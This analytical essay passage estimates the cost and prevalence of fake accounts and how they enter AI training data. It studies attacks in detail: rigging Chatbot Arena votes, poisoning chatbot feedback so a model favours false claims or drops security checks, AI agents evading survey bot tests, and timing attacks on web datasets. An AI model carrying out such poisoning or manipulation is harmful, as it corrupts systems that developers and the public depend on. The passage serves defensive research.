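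There is now some evidence for part of the forecast. *AI agents created thousands of fake accounts* (2026) summarizes a September 2026 New York Times story, which reported that groups linked to Iran, China and Israel had used AI agents to create fake accounts and automate campaigns. Iran and China used open-source systems, which no AI company can monitor once someone has downloaded them. The University of Cambridge mentions an earlier, smaller case, a network of 1,140 accounts on X that used generative AI to hold automated conversations.

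These cases support the claim about numbers, but they don't show that the accounts adapted to their audiences as a swarm would, or that they changed anyone's mind. Some large operations also still rely on people. OpenAI described a Chinese operation that used AI models on its own computers but still employed at least hundreds of staff, with thousands of fake accounts on scores of platforms. If 300 people on $800 a month ran 3,000 accounts, labour would cost $80 per account per month, hundreds of times the price of a verification. Only part of that pay would go on running fake accounts, because the staff also forged documents and reported dissidents' accounts for abuse.

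### The price of an equal share

A simple model combines these costs. Let f be the number of fakes the attacker needs, r the price of getting one working account, T its expected lifetime in months, and m the monthly cost of running it. Keeping f fakes active then costs

f × (r/T + m)

per month. The price r can include anything the attacker spends once to make the account credible.

In a community with 10,000 active honest accounts, an attacker who wants to control half of all accounts needs 10,000 fakes, which cost $1,000 to register at ten cents each. A 10% share costs $111 and a 90% share $9,000. At the average Japanese price, half would cost $49,300. To influence a single vote, the attacker may need the accounts for only a day, so he pays very little beyond the one-time cost of registration.

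Keeping an equal share for months costs more. The table assumes registration costs ten cents and each fake account posts once a day. It uses Musser's figure of 44 cents for a post written by a person, 14 cents for a generated post that a person checks, and one cent for a generated post that nobody checks.

| Average lifetime of a fake | Registration per month | Total, written by people | Total, generated and checked | Total, generated only |
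|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $80 | $132,100 | $42,100 | $3,100 |
| 30 days | $1,000 | $133,000 | $43,000 | $4,000 |
| 7 days | $4,300 | $136,300 | $46,300 | $7,300 |
| 1 day | $30,000 | $162,000 | $72,000 | $33,000 |

When people wrote the posts, registration was only about 3% of the total cost, even if fake accounts lasted just a week. Without human writers or checkers, it is 59%. Making accounts more expensive therefore raises an attacker's total cost by a larger proportion than it used to. If accounts last a week, raising the registration price from ten cents to a dollar increases the total by 28% when people write the posts, but multiplies it by six when a model does. Schroeder and colleagues also suggest symbolic subscription fees. A fee of one dollar a month would add $10,000 to every total in the table, which would more than quadruple the lowest one.

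The one-cent figure is uncertain. It covers generating a single short post. An agent that reads a long discussion before replying processes much more text, which raises the cost, though cheaper models lower it.

If a platform removes 10% of fake accounts each day, they last ten days on average, and replacing them costs the attacker $3,000 a month. That is affordable, but the same detection rate raises the attacker's costs far more if new accounts have to wait before they gain influence. Only about 4% of fakes would survive a 30-day wait, so the attacker would have to register 24 accounts for each one that gains influence. Registration would then cost about $71,000 a month, and daily posts during the wait would cost nearly as much again. The combination works this way only if the platform can recognise fakes that are behaving well.

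The model assumes that a platform removes fakes one at a time, but a platform may find a whole network at once. UA.News' *Researchers uncover inflated views of fakes about US Democrats* describes a pro-Russian campaign on X before the 2026 midterm elections. X suspended 80% of the accounts that Bloomberg had linked to the campaign, but new ones kept appearing. In the community of 10,000, removing 80% of the fakes would cut the attacker's share from 50% to 17%, but the attacker could register replacements for $800.

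The model also assumes that the price per account stays the same however many the attacker buys. That is reasonable for 10,000 accounts, because sellers hold millions of verifications for countries such as the United States and the United Kingdom. It fails for the largest platforms, where the attacker would have to match a billion honest accounts. At ten cents each, that would cost $100 million, but the price would rise as he bought more, and he would probably run out of phone numbers to buy long before he reached a billion.

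### Whether writing was ever the obstacle

These savings may not matter much, because writing may never have been what limited influence operations. Musser says that maintaining a large network of accounts often costs more than producing the content, and that the difficulty of hiding such networks limits their size. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* describes a Russian team of 400 people that published almost 1,000 items a week at its height in 2016. That is two or three items per person per week, far below the hourly quotas Musser found. The count may miss much of what the team posted, or most of the team's work may have been something other than writing.

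Posts also need an audience. Schroeder and colleagues report that 1% of users saw 70% of the same Russian organisation's 2016 Twitter posts, and that researchers found no effect on opinions or turnout. They attribute this partly to the limits of human labour, which AI could remove. A sceptic would reply that a thousand times as many posts may only reach the same 1%.

Recent cases give the sceptic some support. OpenAI investigated a network that had posted at least thousands of comments on TikTok and Facebook. None of the comments it found had ten or more replies, likes or shares, and most had none. Another campaign made false claims that ChatGPT users' data had leaked, but OpenAI found no sign that the claims spread beyond X or that genuine accounts with large followings repeated them. But these reports cover only operations that OpenAI caught, and more successful ones may be harder to catch.

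Operators' payments for distribution also suggest that attention is scarcer than text. Myers reports in *US political campaigns tap Indian bot networks to influence voters* that accounts based mostly in India spread videos supporting a candidate in Michigan's 2026 Senate primary, earning the posters $1 to $5 per thousand views. A million views would cost $1,000 to $5,000, while a model can write a post for about a cent. Fake views are easier to get, but they don't bring real interest. One video in the pro-Russian campaign on X had 155,300 views, two likes and no reposts. DiResta (2026) likewise accepts in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that generative AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but leaves open whether those campaigns influence public opinion.

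This argument is strong for persuasion but much weaker for attacks on learning systems. A fake rating changes a film's average even if nobody reads the review beside it. A comment with no likes can still become training data unless the developer selects for popularity. The attacker also doesn't need followers if the system gives every account the same weight.

Detection is a more serious obstacle to such attacks, since a platform that finds a fake account can discard what it contributed. But the platform has to do so before the data is used. OpenAI found one operation whose accounts often seemed to exist only to make a single post, which other accounts then replied to, so removing such an account a week later would not hurt the operator.

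## How much activity on platforms is inauthentic

If fake accounts cost ten cents each, attackers might already hold a large share of the accounts on some platforms. The number of fakes that platforms remove is a poor measure of that share, although it is enormous and is the evidence people quote most often. A platform can remove a billion accounts in a year without ever having many fakes at one time.

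### Removals

TikTok removed 86,288,705 fake accounts in the first quarter of 2026, according to the Associated Press of Pakistan's *TikTok removes 184 mln videos globally, 22.5 mln in Pakistan*. The total for the previous quarter was 147.7 million according to Arab News' *TikTok reinforces commitment to a safer digital space in MENA* (2026), and 143.8 million according to BOL News' *TikTok updates users on policy enforcement in Q4 2025 results*. By either count, removals fell by about 40% from one quarter to the next. Perhaps fewer people tried to open fake accounts, TikTok blocked more of them at registration, or it caught fewer.

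Wifredo Fernández, a government affairs executive at X, told British MPs in March 2026 that X had permanently suspended about 800 million accounts in 2024 for spam and platform manipulation (Foreign Affairs Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). The company's half-yearly totals add up to roughly the same number, with 464 million suspensions in the first half of the year (Fortune, 2024) and 335.7 million in the second (X, *Global Transparency Report H2 2024*). That is more accounts than X has users, whether it has about 300 million a month (de Wolfe, *X suspends 800 million accounts in one year over manipulation attempts*) or 600 million, a figure one of the MPs had found.

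The committee's chair asked whether X had more inauthentic accounts than authentic ones. Fernández replied that X doesn't count the suspended accounts as users and suspends many of them before they post anything.

Fernández's later letter, *Follow-ups from March Committee hearing* (2026), makes the trend hard to determine. In it, X reports 465.9 million suspensions from October 2023 to September 2024 and 282.6 million over the following year. That is 748.5 million over two years that include all of 2024, but X had already reported about 799 million for 2024 alone. The letter uses different policy names for the two years, so the categories may differ.

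Facebook's numbers are larger still. Meta removed about 1.1 billion fake accounts from Facebook in the last quarter of 2025, and found 99.9% of them before any user reported them (Meta, 2026). Both figures cover only the accounts Meta removed, so they leave out fakes that nobody has noticed.

Facebook's removals also don't show a surge after chatbots became common. PPC Land gives yearly totals compiled by VAB, a trade body for video advertisers that compete with Meta. Facebook removed 6.5 billion accounts in 2021, 5.8 billion in 2022, 2.6 billion in 2023, 4.3 billion in 2024 and 3.5 billion in 2025. As PPC Land points out, a high total can reflect strict enforcement, a large problem or both. The fall after 2022 could likewise reflect looser enforcement, a smaller problem or both.

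Some removals are also mistakes. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta's automated moderation has deleted real people's accounts, and that often the only way to appeal is through more AI. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* puts the precision of its enforcement on Facebook at about 91% in the first half of 2026. That figure covers enforcement in general, and Meta has not claimed that it applies to fake accounts. If it did, 1.1 billion removals in one quarter would include about 100 million errors.

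### How many fakes are live at once

*Prevalence* is the share of accounts or activity that is inauthentic at a given moment. To get from removals to prevalence, one needs to know how long fakes last. If fakes arrive at a steady rate and the platform eventually removes them all, then

number live at once = arrivals per day × average lifetime in days.

TikTok's removals in the first quarter of 2026 averaged about 0.96 million a day. The table shows what that rate implies for different account lifetimes, assuming a billion real accounts, a round figure for a platform with more than a billion users.

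| Average lifetime of a fake | Fakes live at once | Share of all accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 40,000 | 0.004% |
| 1 day | 1 million | 0.1% |
| 30 days | 29 million | 2.8% |
| 1 year | 350 million | 26% |

The same number of removals could therefore mean that there are almost no live fakes or that fakes make up a quarter of all accounts. An average lifetime of a year is unlikely for the fakes TikTok catches, since platforms catch many fakes early. X blocks billions of attempts to create accounts every day, according to Fernández, and Meta detects many fakes within minutes.

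The table omits fakes that TikTok never catches. If another 50,000 arrived each day, escaped detection, and stayed active for two years on average, they would be only 5% of arrivals, but about 36 million of them would be live at once, more than all the detected fakes in the 30-day row. Removal figures therefore give the poorest coverage of long-lived fakes, which contribute most to prevalence.

### Meta's estimate

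Meta also directly estimates the prevalence of fake accounts on Facebook. The 2025 figures come from its reports under the EU's disinformation code, one for the first half of the year and one for the second (Meta, 2026). The early 2019 figures come from *Facebook takes down more than 3 billion fake accounts in 6 months* (Youn, 2019).

| Quarter | Fakes removed | Estimated share that is fake |
|---|---|---|
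| Q1 2019 | 2.19 billion | 5% of monthly users |
| Q1 2025 | 1 billion | 3% of monthly users |
| Q2 2025 | 687 million | 4% of monthly users |
| Q3 2025 | 692 million | 4% of daily users |
| Q4 2025 | 1.1 billion | 5% of daily users |

The number of fake accounts Facebook removes doesn't track how many remain. *Facebook Removed 2.2 Billion Fake Accounts This Year* (Segarra, 2019) reports that Facebook had 2.38 billion monthly users in early 2019, so the estimated 5% that were fake came to about 119 million. By 2025 it had more than 3 billion users, and 4% of 3 billion is 120 million. The estimated number of live fakes had hardly changed, although Facebook was removing less than a third as many per quarter.

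If Facebook eventually removes every fake, dividing the number of live fakes by daily removals gives their average lifetime, which was about 5 days in early 2019 and 16 days in the second quarter of 2025. Lifetimes vary a lot around that average. If Facebook removed 90% of the 2025 fakes within minutes, the other 10% would have to last more than five months on average to account for 120 million live ones. Most fakes that a user meets would then be long-lived accounts.

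The small changes in the table mean little because Meta rounds to whole percentages and switched from monthly to daily users in mid-2025. Programs may log in every day while many people don't, so fakes can be a larger share of daily users than of monthly ones.

Meta's definition of a fake account also differs from the one used here. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* includes personal profiles set up for a business or a pet, which may deceive nobody. A person who opens three accounts in his own name has three votes in a learning system, but those accounts may not count as fake under Meta's definition. PPC Land reports that Meta has not published figures for false and duplicate accounts in its financial filings since 2023.

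Prevalence estimates depend on reviewers recognising violations. Meta, quoted in Social Media Today, attributed an apparent rise in another kind of violation largely to changes in reviewer training and workflows, which affected how reviewers labelled samples. According to its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026*, Meta also plans to use AI to help measure prevalence. That change could also make new estimates hard to compare with earlier ones.

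Social Media Today adds that many people doubt the 4% figure because they come across so many fake profiles. Both the figure and their experience could be accurate. If 4% of accounts are fake and each sends 24 times as many friend requests as a real person, fake accounts send half of all friend requests.

### Correcting for detector errors

Outside researchers usually can't see the phone numbers and devices behind accounts, so they run a detector on a sample of public profiles and count how many it flags. The flagged share, q, is not the prevalence, p, because the detector misses some bots and flags some people. If it flags a share TPR of bots (the true-positive rate) and a share FPR of real people (the false-positive rate), then

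q = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR,

and solving for p gives

p = (q − FPR)/(TPR − FPR).

Suppose a detector flags 1,500 of 10,000 accounts, so the flagged share, q, is 15%. If it catches 80% of bots and wrongly flags 10% of people, the actual share of bots, p, is 0.05/0.70, or about 7%. Of the 1,500 flagged accounts, about 570 are bots and 930 are people. The next table varies the false-positive rate, with the number of flags and the true-positive rate held fixed.

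| False-positive rate | Estimated share of bots |
|---|---|
| 0% | 19% |
| 5% | 13% |
| 10% | 7% |
| 14% | 1.5% |

Two research teams could run the same detector on the same accounts and publish bot counts that differ by a factor of ten, just because they disagree about how often the detector mistakes people for bots. They can measure that error rate on accounts they already know to be people or bots, but those accounts may not resemble the rest of the platform. A detector tested on celebrities and obvious spammers may do much worse on people who mostly repost football scores.

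This is one reason published bot shares for X vary so much. Before Elon Musk bought the company, then called Twitter, it told investors that fewer than 5% of its daily users were false or spam accounts. At the March hearing, an MP cited 2024 academic research that put inauthentic accounts at around 12% of active users. Fernández didn't know the research, and said X was "quite confident" that its active users were authentic.

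These figures also cover different groups of accounts. An estimate for daily users excludes accounts that log in once a month, and an estimate for accounts discussing an election may include a far higher share of bots than the platform as a whole. The results also depend on how "inauthentic" is defined. A bot detector looks for automation, so it may flag a weather bot that deceives no one and miss a person who runs ten false personas by hand.

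### Accounts run by language models

Generative models can make these estimates worse by lowering a detector's true-positive rate without anyone noticing. Suppose bots double from 10% to 20% of accounts, while the share of them that a detector catches falls from 80% to 40%. If its false-positive rate stays at 5%, the share of all accounts it flags falls from 12.5% to 12%. Researchers who still assumed a true-positive rate of 80% would conclude that bots had become slightly rarer.

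In *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (2023), Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer studied the network of 1,140 X accounts mentioned earlier, which they found because some accounts had mistakenly posted text that identified its source as a language model. The accounts' coordination also exposed them, but detectors designed to recognise generated text failed to distinguish them from human accounts. An operator who filters out such posts would escape this kind of search, so 1,140 is a minimum for one network, not an estimate of how common such accounts were.

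In July 2026, X removed 42,000 chatbot accounts that posted automated replies, according to The News International's *X removes 42,000 AI chatbot accounts, wins praise from users*. That is about 0.014% of 300 million users, and at its 2024 rate X suspended that many accounts every 28 minutes. The figure includes only accounts that X found and chose to remove, so it doesn't measure what share of replies on X comes from language models.

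Some of those accounts also may not have been fake. Nikita Bier, X's head of product, objected to using AI to engage with people "without a human in the loop", which a real person can do from an account in their own name. Such an account is automated but doesn't misrepresent who runs it. It can still distort a learning system that counts a thousand generated replies as a thousand human opinions.

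### Testing platforms with bought engagement

A researcher who buys fake likes knows which likes are fake without needing a detector. NATO StratCom COE tests platforms this way. Its criteria in *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (2026) include whether platforms block the creation of inauthentic accounts, whether they remove the accounts and their activity, and how they respond to reports. The experiment also compares the prices of services that sell fake engagement and how much engagement they deliver at first.

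Such a test can measure how much bought engagement a platform misses, which removal counts leave out. It can't measure prevalence, because it doesn't show how many other customers the sellers have. If 80% of the researchers' purchased likes survived, for example, the platform would be catching only a fifth of this kind of engagement, but fake likes might still be 1% or 30% of all likes. The test also covers only services that sell to strangers, and a government that runs its own accounts may be harder to catch.

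### Accounts, posts and views

Even an accurate estimate of the share of accounts that are fake can differ greatly from the share of posts that are fake. Nina Jankowicz told a UK parliamentary committee that in 2024 her organisation had identified 1,100 likely automated accounts that posted hundreds of times a day and repeatedly shared Russian propaganda within a minute of its appearance. When it checked again, more than 800 of them were still active, and the network had posted over 11.1 million times in the past year.

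The 800 accounts averaged about 38 posts each per day. In a community where 30,400 honest people each post once a day, they would make up 2.6% of the accounts but write half of the posts. The accounts also survived after outsiders had noticed them, which shows why average lifetimes are so uncertain.

View and like counts are a poor measure of how much activity is inauthentic. The chair of the Foreign Affairs Committee, citing the BBC World Service, said that disinformation on TikTok around Moldova's 2025 elections drew 23 million views and 860,000 likes. Some of those may have come from fake accounts and some from real people who liked what they saw. Both kinds of likes affect a recommendation algorithm that learns from them, but only the fake ones count towards the attacker fraction.

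### Spammers and propagandists

Most fake accounts don't belong to people trying to influence elections. Meta says that many of the accounts it removes are used in financially motivated spam campaigns. The six covert influence networks in its threat report for the first half of 2026 had about 1,450 Facebook accounts in total, roughly one for every 760,000 fakes that Facebook removed in the last quarter of 2025. Criminal scam centres also account for only a small share. According to PPC Land, Meta disrupted nearly 12 million accounts linked to them across Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp in the first half of 2025, when it removed about 1.7 billion fakes from Facebook alone.

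A five-star rating from a fake account changes a restaurant's median or average score by the same amount whether a spammer or a propagandist runs the account. But spammers mostly work for different customers and try to move results in different directions, whereas worst-case analyses in robust learning assume that all attackers cooperate. If 4% of accounts are fake and belong to thousands of operators, no single operator controls close to 4%.

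The small count of propaganda accounts includes only networks that somebody has found, so the true number could be larger. The chair of the Foreign Affairs Committee described 1,300 accounts on X that posed as Scottish nationalists but operated from Iran. They had 224 million views between them and stopped posting when Iran's internet shut down, though few operations reveal themselves so clearly. X later acted against some of the accounts, which Fernández credited to both its own detection and outside reports.

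### How close attackers are to one half

None of these measurements shows attackers near a majority on a whole platform. Meta's estimates for Facebook are between 3% and 5%, and the highest figure cited for X at the hearing was about 12%. Undetected fakes could make the true shares higher, but they would reach one half only if detection were very poor. If half of Facebook's monthly users were fake and Meta's reviewers found only 4%, they would be recognising one fake in twelve. If they recognised a third of fakes, which is already a pessimistic assumption, the true share would be 12%. For half of X to be fake, the method behind the 12% figure would have to have caught fewer than one fake in four.

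It is therefore reasonable to assume that attackers control between 3% and about 15% of accounts on a large platform, and to treat any figure near 50% as unsupported. The range is much wider for posts, likes and friend requests, because fake accounts can be far more active than real people.

Estimates for a whole platform can't rule out a fake majority in a small community. If 1,000 honest accounts discuss a town's affairs on Facebook, an attacker needs 1,000 fakes to match them, about one in every 120,000 of the fakes Meta thinks are live. Even a random sample of 100,000 Facebook accounts would probably include none from that community, so it couldn't be used to detect that half the community's accounts were fake. The 1,300 Iranian accounts were about 0.0004% of X's monthly users, but if 5,000 real accounts regularly argued about Scottish independence, the fakes would have made up 21% of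 the participants in that debate.

The share in a small community can also change quickly. David Agranovich, who leads Meta's work against such threats, told the committee that accounts with little activity, many of them in Romania and Moldova, had turned to the war in Ukraine within about a week of Russia's invasion. Dormant accounts hardly appear in an estimate based on active users. An attacker with 1,000 dormant accounts could stay out of the town's discussions in every quarter that Meta measures, then control half of the accounts there in the week before a vote.

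## Where fake accounts enter training data

As with one town's discussions, most things a system learns from its users depend on only part of its data. A site learns how good a film is from the people who rated it, so the fraction that matters is that of attackers among those raters, not among all members.

An attacker can buy 20 fake accounts for $2, at ten cents each. On a site with ten million users, they make up only 0.0002% of accounts, but they can supply half of the ratings for a film that has 20 honest ratings.

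The attacker can also reuse each account to rate many films. Suppose the ten million honest users rate 20 films each, and 10,000 fakes do the same. The fakes are then 0.1% of accounts and supply 0.1% of ratings, so their overall activity doesn't stand out. But the attacker can direct his 200,000 ratings to the films where they have the most effect. If he chooses films with 20 honest ratings each, he can match the honest ratings on 10,000 of them at once.

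An attacker needs half of the accounts to take control of a median, but far fewer to reverse a close comparison. If h honest people choose between two options and one option leads by mh votes, then mh fakes who all back the other option produce a tie, and they make up m/(1 + m) of all voters. With 1,000 honest people and a lead of two percentage points, that is 20 fakes, or just under 2% of the total. Using the median doesn't help, because the median of votes for two options is the majority's choice.

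### Recommender systems

In research on recommender systems, *shilling* means using fake user profiles to promote or demote an item. *Shilling Black-box Recommender Systems by Learning to Generate Fake User Profiles* (2022) explains that these systems are vulnerable because they accept data from their users. Attackers usually can't see how the recommender works, but they can often read real users' ratings on public pages.

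Each account contributes a profile, the set of items it has rated, and can normally rate each item only once. *Attacking Recommender Systems with Augmented User Profiles* (2020) measures an attacker's budget by the number of fake profiles and the number of ratings in each. Increasing either makes the attack more effective and more expensive.

*Single-User Injection for Invisible Shilling Attack against Recommender Systems* (Huang, 2023) reduced the number of fake profiles to one and reported "promising" results. One profile among 10,000 users is an attacker fraction of 0.01%. Even among the raters of a film with 20 honest ratings, it is only about 5%. A single profile couldn't change that film's median rating much, but a recommender doesn't treat each film separately. Huang models the site as a network that links users to the items they rated, where one well-placed profile may affect recommendations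 to many other people.

Sites can filter out profiles that look abnormal, so researchers have designed fakes that look ordinary. In *Shilling Recommender Systems by Generating Side-feature-aware Fake User Profiles*, Wang and Du (2025) generate profiles that also imitate *side features*, the information other than ratings that some recommenders use. They report that the attacks are strong on benchmark datasets and that the profiles remain hard to detect.

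Results on benchmark data don't show how well these attacks would get past a live site's own checks. Fake engagement is sold outside the laboratory, and NATO StratCom COE buys it to test platforms. But even when a fake like is not removed, the platform may not have recommended the post to anyone else.

### Votes on a model leaderboard

Chatbot Arena ranks language models by showing users two anonymous answers and asking which is better. Developers also train chatbots on comparisons of this kind. The leaderboard is itself a small learning system, which fits a rating to each model so that the gap between two ratings predicts how often one model beats the other. On the usual scale, the higher-rated model wins with probability

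1/(1 + 10^(−gap/400)).

A ten-point gap gives a win rate of only 51.4%. In 2,000 direct comparisons, that is about 1,029 wins to 971, so 58 fake votes would erase the lead.

Two papers from January 2025 used about 1.7 million real votes to simulate manipulation of the leaderboard. To favour a model, an attacker first has to recognise its answers. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) found that an attacker could do this with over 95% accuracy for most models. The table gives some of the paper's estimates. An interaction is any prompt the attacker submits, whether or not he then votes, and the last column is the rigged share of all votes on that model.

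| Model | Change in rank | Existing votes on the model | Rigged votes | Interactions | Rigged share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5th to 4th | 47,703 | 322 | 18,000 | 0.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5th to 1st | 47,703 | 3,127 | 206,000 | 6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2nd to 1st | 20,071 | 696 | 45,000 | 3% |
| LLaMA 13B | 129th to 125th | 2,443 | 381 | 24,000 | 13% |

All of these attacks need far fewer than half of the votes on the model. Obscure models take fewer votes to move, but those votes are a larger share of the total.

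The attacker in these simulations needs so many interactions because he votes only when he recognises his chosen model, which appears in about 1% of comparisons. In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) rigged every comparison instead. All the ratings depend on one another, so a vote between two other models can also help the chosen one. Their method could raise a model's rank with only hundreds of votes. In one demonstration, it lifted a model by 15 places, while about 27,000 ordinary votes lifted it by one.

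Chatbot Arena lets an account vote more than once, so its protection depends on how many votes each account can cast and how much each account costs. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* calculates the cost of an attack by adding the price of the accounts, the cost of each action and a one-time cost of about $440 for software that recognises the target model. Without defences, one account is enough and the $440 is nearly the whole cost. If the site limited each account to 100 interactions, raising Claude 3.5 Sonnet from fifth to first would take 2,060 accounts, which would add only $206 at ten cents each.

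Making each action expensive works much better. If the site rejected prompts that someone had already used, the attacker would have to prepare a new one each time, at an estimated $2.20 per prompt. The same attack would cost about $453,000. This defence is weaker against a company promoting its own model, because the company may be able to recognise the model's answers without such preparation, for example through a hidden watermark.

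The site can also look for accounts with unusual preferences. In the simulations, this exposed attackers who voted at random when their chosen model was absent, but not those who voted according to the public ranking. Publishing slightly inaccurate ratings exposed those attackers too, but made the leaderboard less accurate.

Chatbot Arena already had bot protection, rate limits and detection of malicious users, and was adding logins and further bot checks. In January 2025 its operators knew of no attempts to manipulate its rankings, but an attacker who votes like everybody else in most comparisons would be hard to notice.

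### Ratings from chatbot users

Chatbot companies collect ratings from ordinary users and periodically use them to retrain their models. A user can choose what to ask and which answers to reward, but can't write the answers that enter the training data. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether one user could change what a model tells everyone else through prompts and ratings alone.

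In one experiment, researchers trained Zephyr-7B, a small open model, on 2,000 rated answers, 200 of them from an attacker. In one test, the attacker promoted the claim that an imaginary animal existed. When later given a true and a false statement about the animal, the model chose the false one 65% of the time, up from 5%. For false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to 81%. The model's scores on a general knowledge test barely changed, so a developer who checked only those scores would have missed the attack.

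The number of malicious ratings mattered more than their share, as with the poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues studied. One hundred malicious ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones still made the model choose the false news 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues suggest that ordinary ratings don't counteract the attack because they concern other subjects. If nobody else asks about the imaginary animal, all the ratings on that subject come from the attacker.

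The results on false claims are weaker than they first appear, because the model usually had to pick one of two statements. When it could answer freely, it did not repeat the planted claims at any volume in the main experiments. It repeated a false claim only when the attacker supplied 5,000 of 10,000 ratings, and then in 16% of answers. Hillel and colleagues describe the results of a second training method, DPO, as comparable, but the figures they report are much lower, at 11% for multiple choice and 5% for free answers.

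Insecure code is more worrying. With 200 malicious ratings, the model left out a standard security check in 60% of its free-form answers to coding questions. Hillel and colleagues think this attack worked better because the model could already write the insecure version, so training only had to make that version more likely.

These experiments count every rating, so one user could submit all 200. If a company accepted only one rating per account, the attacker would need 200 accounts, which would cost about $20. Commercial services may also filter ratings in ways that experiments on open models can't reproduce.

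### Paid surveys and labelling

Researchers pay strangers online to answer surveys, and AI developers pay them to label data, sometimes on the same platforms. An account usually completes a given survey once, so it counts as one respondent. Filters for bad responses rely heavily on *attention checks*, which are questions that a careless person or a simple bot gets wrong.

Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI respondent that passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks. It also declined 97.7% of the tasks that some researchers use to expose AI because few people can do them, such as writing code in an old programming language. Each survey cost about five cents to complete and would typically pay $1.50.

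On most other routes an attacker has to pay for influence, but each fake survey response earns a profit of about $1.45. Even a fraudster who doesn't care about the results therefore has a reason to fill surveys with false data. Pew Research Center's *Q&A* (2026) describes a hypothetical person who earns $30,000 a month with five AI accounts, which works out to 200 one-dollar surveys per account per day.

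An attacker who does care about the results may need very few fake responses. Westwood examined seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign, with 1,599 respondents on average. In these polls, 10 to 52 fake responses, or 0.6% to 3% of the total, would have changed which candidate was ahead. This is about what the formula m/(1 + m) gives for leads of that size. Moving the result beyond the margin of error would have taken 55 to 97 fake responses.

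These are calculations, and nobody inserted fake responses into real polls. The attacker would also need accounts on the right survey panel and an invitation to the right poll. Westwood thinks polls that recruit through random telephone numbers or home addresses are probably immune. Pew, for example, recruits by writing to randomly chosen addresses. Its panel members take fewer than two surveys a month on average, and each has only one account, so nobody can gain influence by registering more.

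### How many survey responses come from AI

Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) provide the best measurements in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They tried 12 tests on AI agents and on people who took the survey in person, then kept the five that AI agents often failed and people rarely failed. The table gives the share of respondents who failed at least one of the five.

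| Source | Respondents | Failed at least one test |
|---|---|---|
| People surveyed in person | 211 | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 200 | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 105 | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 76 | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics | 102 | 19.6% |
| MTurk, through CloudResearch | 100 | 41.0% |

With samples this small, the ranking of the platforms in the middle is uncertain, but MTurk clearly differs from the others. (It stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026.) The failures also affected the survey's results. When respondents rated how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys, the average was 2.33 on MTurk and 0.86 in person. After Zhang and colleagues removed the suspect responses, the MTurk average fell to 1.22, which was no longer significantly different from the in-person average.

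The 41% differs from the attacker fraction in a Sybil attack, because a real worker who lets a chatbot answer still has one account, and 40 such workers have no common goal. Some of the 41% may not have used an AI agent, since a person who looks up answers or pastes text can also fail. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot study in which 45% of Prolific participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open-ended question.

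The tests caught all six AI agents that independent experts had designed without knowing what the tests were. The most effective test measured how respondents typed. Westwood produced his test answers without running the part of his software that imitates human typing, so his 99.8% doesn't show that his system would have passed.

An agent designed with full knowledge of the tests escaped detection every time, but each survey took it 22.5 minutes, compared with 8.2 for a person, and cost $6.23 to earn $1. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such agents are unlikely to be common. This is convincing about fraudsters who want the money, but much less so about propagandists, because at $6.23 each, the 52 responses that would have flipped the least close of the 2024 polls would cost about $324.

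Researchers disagree about how serious the problem already is. In *Will online behavioral research follow the fate of online survey research?*, Van der Stigchel, Strauch and colleagues (2026) found that several of 39 Prolific participants had reaction times resembling simulated bot data. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), who include a Prolific employee and a former adviser to the company, reply that these warnings overstate the case and confuse different risks. The journal that published the warnings rejected their reply. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* covers a study, also partly by Prolific employees, which found that chatbots had not yet infiltrated survey data. Natalia Pinzón, an outside researcher quoted in the article, called the analysis "rigorous" but sees a broader problem that includes coordinated fraud by people.

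The measurements by Zhang and colleagues suggest that both sides are partly right. Prolific's failure rate was not significantly higher than that of people surveyed in person, which supports the sceptics about that platform. But their conclusion doesn't hold for MTurk, where the rate was nearly seven times as high. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, found that removing bogus respondents afterwards generally improves a poll, but that no single method does so reliably.

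### Web text

Developers who train on web pages count documents rather than accounts, and an attacker with his own website needs no accounts. In 2023 it was still unclear whether he could reliably get a page into a large dataset. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) examined ten popular datasets and introduced two attacks that would guarantee that malicious examples were included. Its authors knew of no case in which anyone had poisoned such a dataset outside a test.

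One of the attacks depended on timing. Dataset builders often copy a page at a single moment, so false text can enter the dataset even if a moderator deletes it soon afterwards. The attacker then has to control only one version of one page. The paper proposes copying pages in a random order, or waiting before including new text and applying any corrections that trusted moderators make in the meantime. These defences work however many accounts the attacker has.

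When a chatbot repeats a false claim, it is often unclear whether the claim came from its training data, because many chatbots also search the web before they answer.

A recent example is Wedgewood Polls, a supposed polling firm that appeared in June 2026 and admitted in October that it had fabricated data. Innovating for the Public Good had been monitoring how seven AI platforms answered voters' questions about 63 competitive US elections, and it found the firm's figures in answers about 15 of them (*FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS*, 2026). Major polling aggregators, including The New York Times, had also picked up Wedgewood's numbers.

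The firm did not need many fake accounts, because in a local race with only two honest polls, two fabricated ones would make up half the evidence. An aggregator that publishes them also makes them look more credible. But the firm was only months old, so the chatbots probably found its polls by searching the web rather than by training on them. Removing the polls from the web would correct answers that rely on search, but would not change a model already trained on them.

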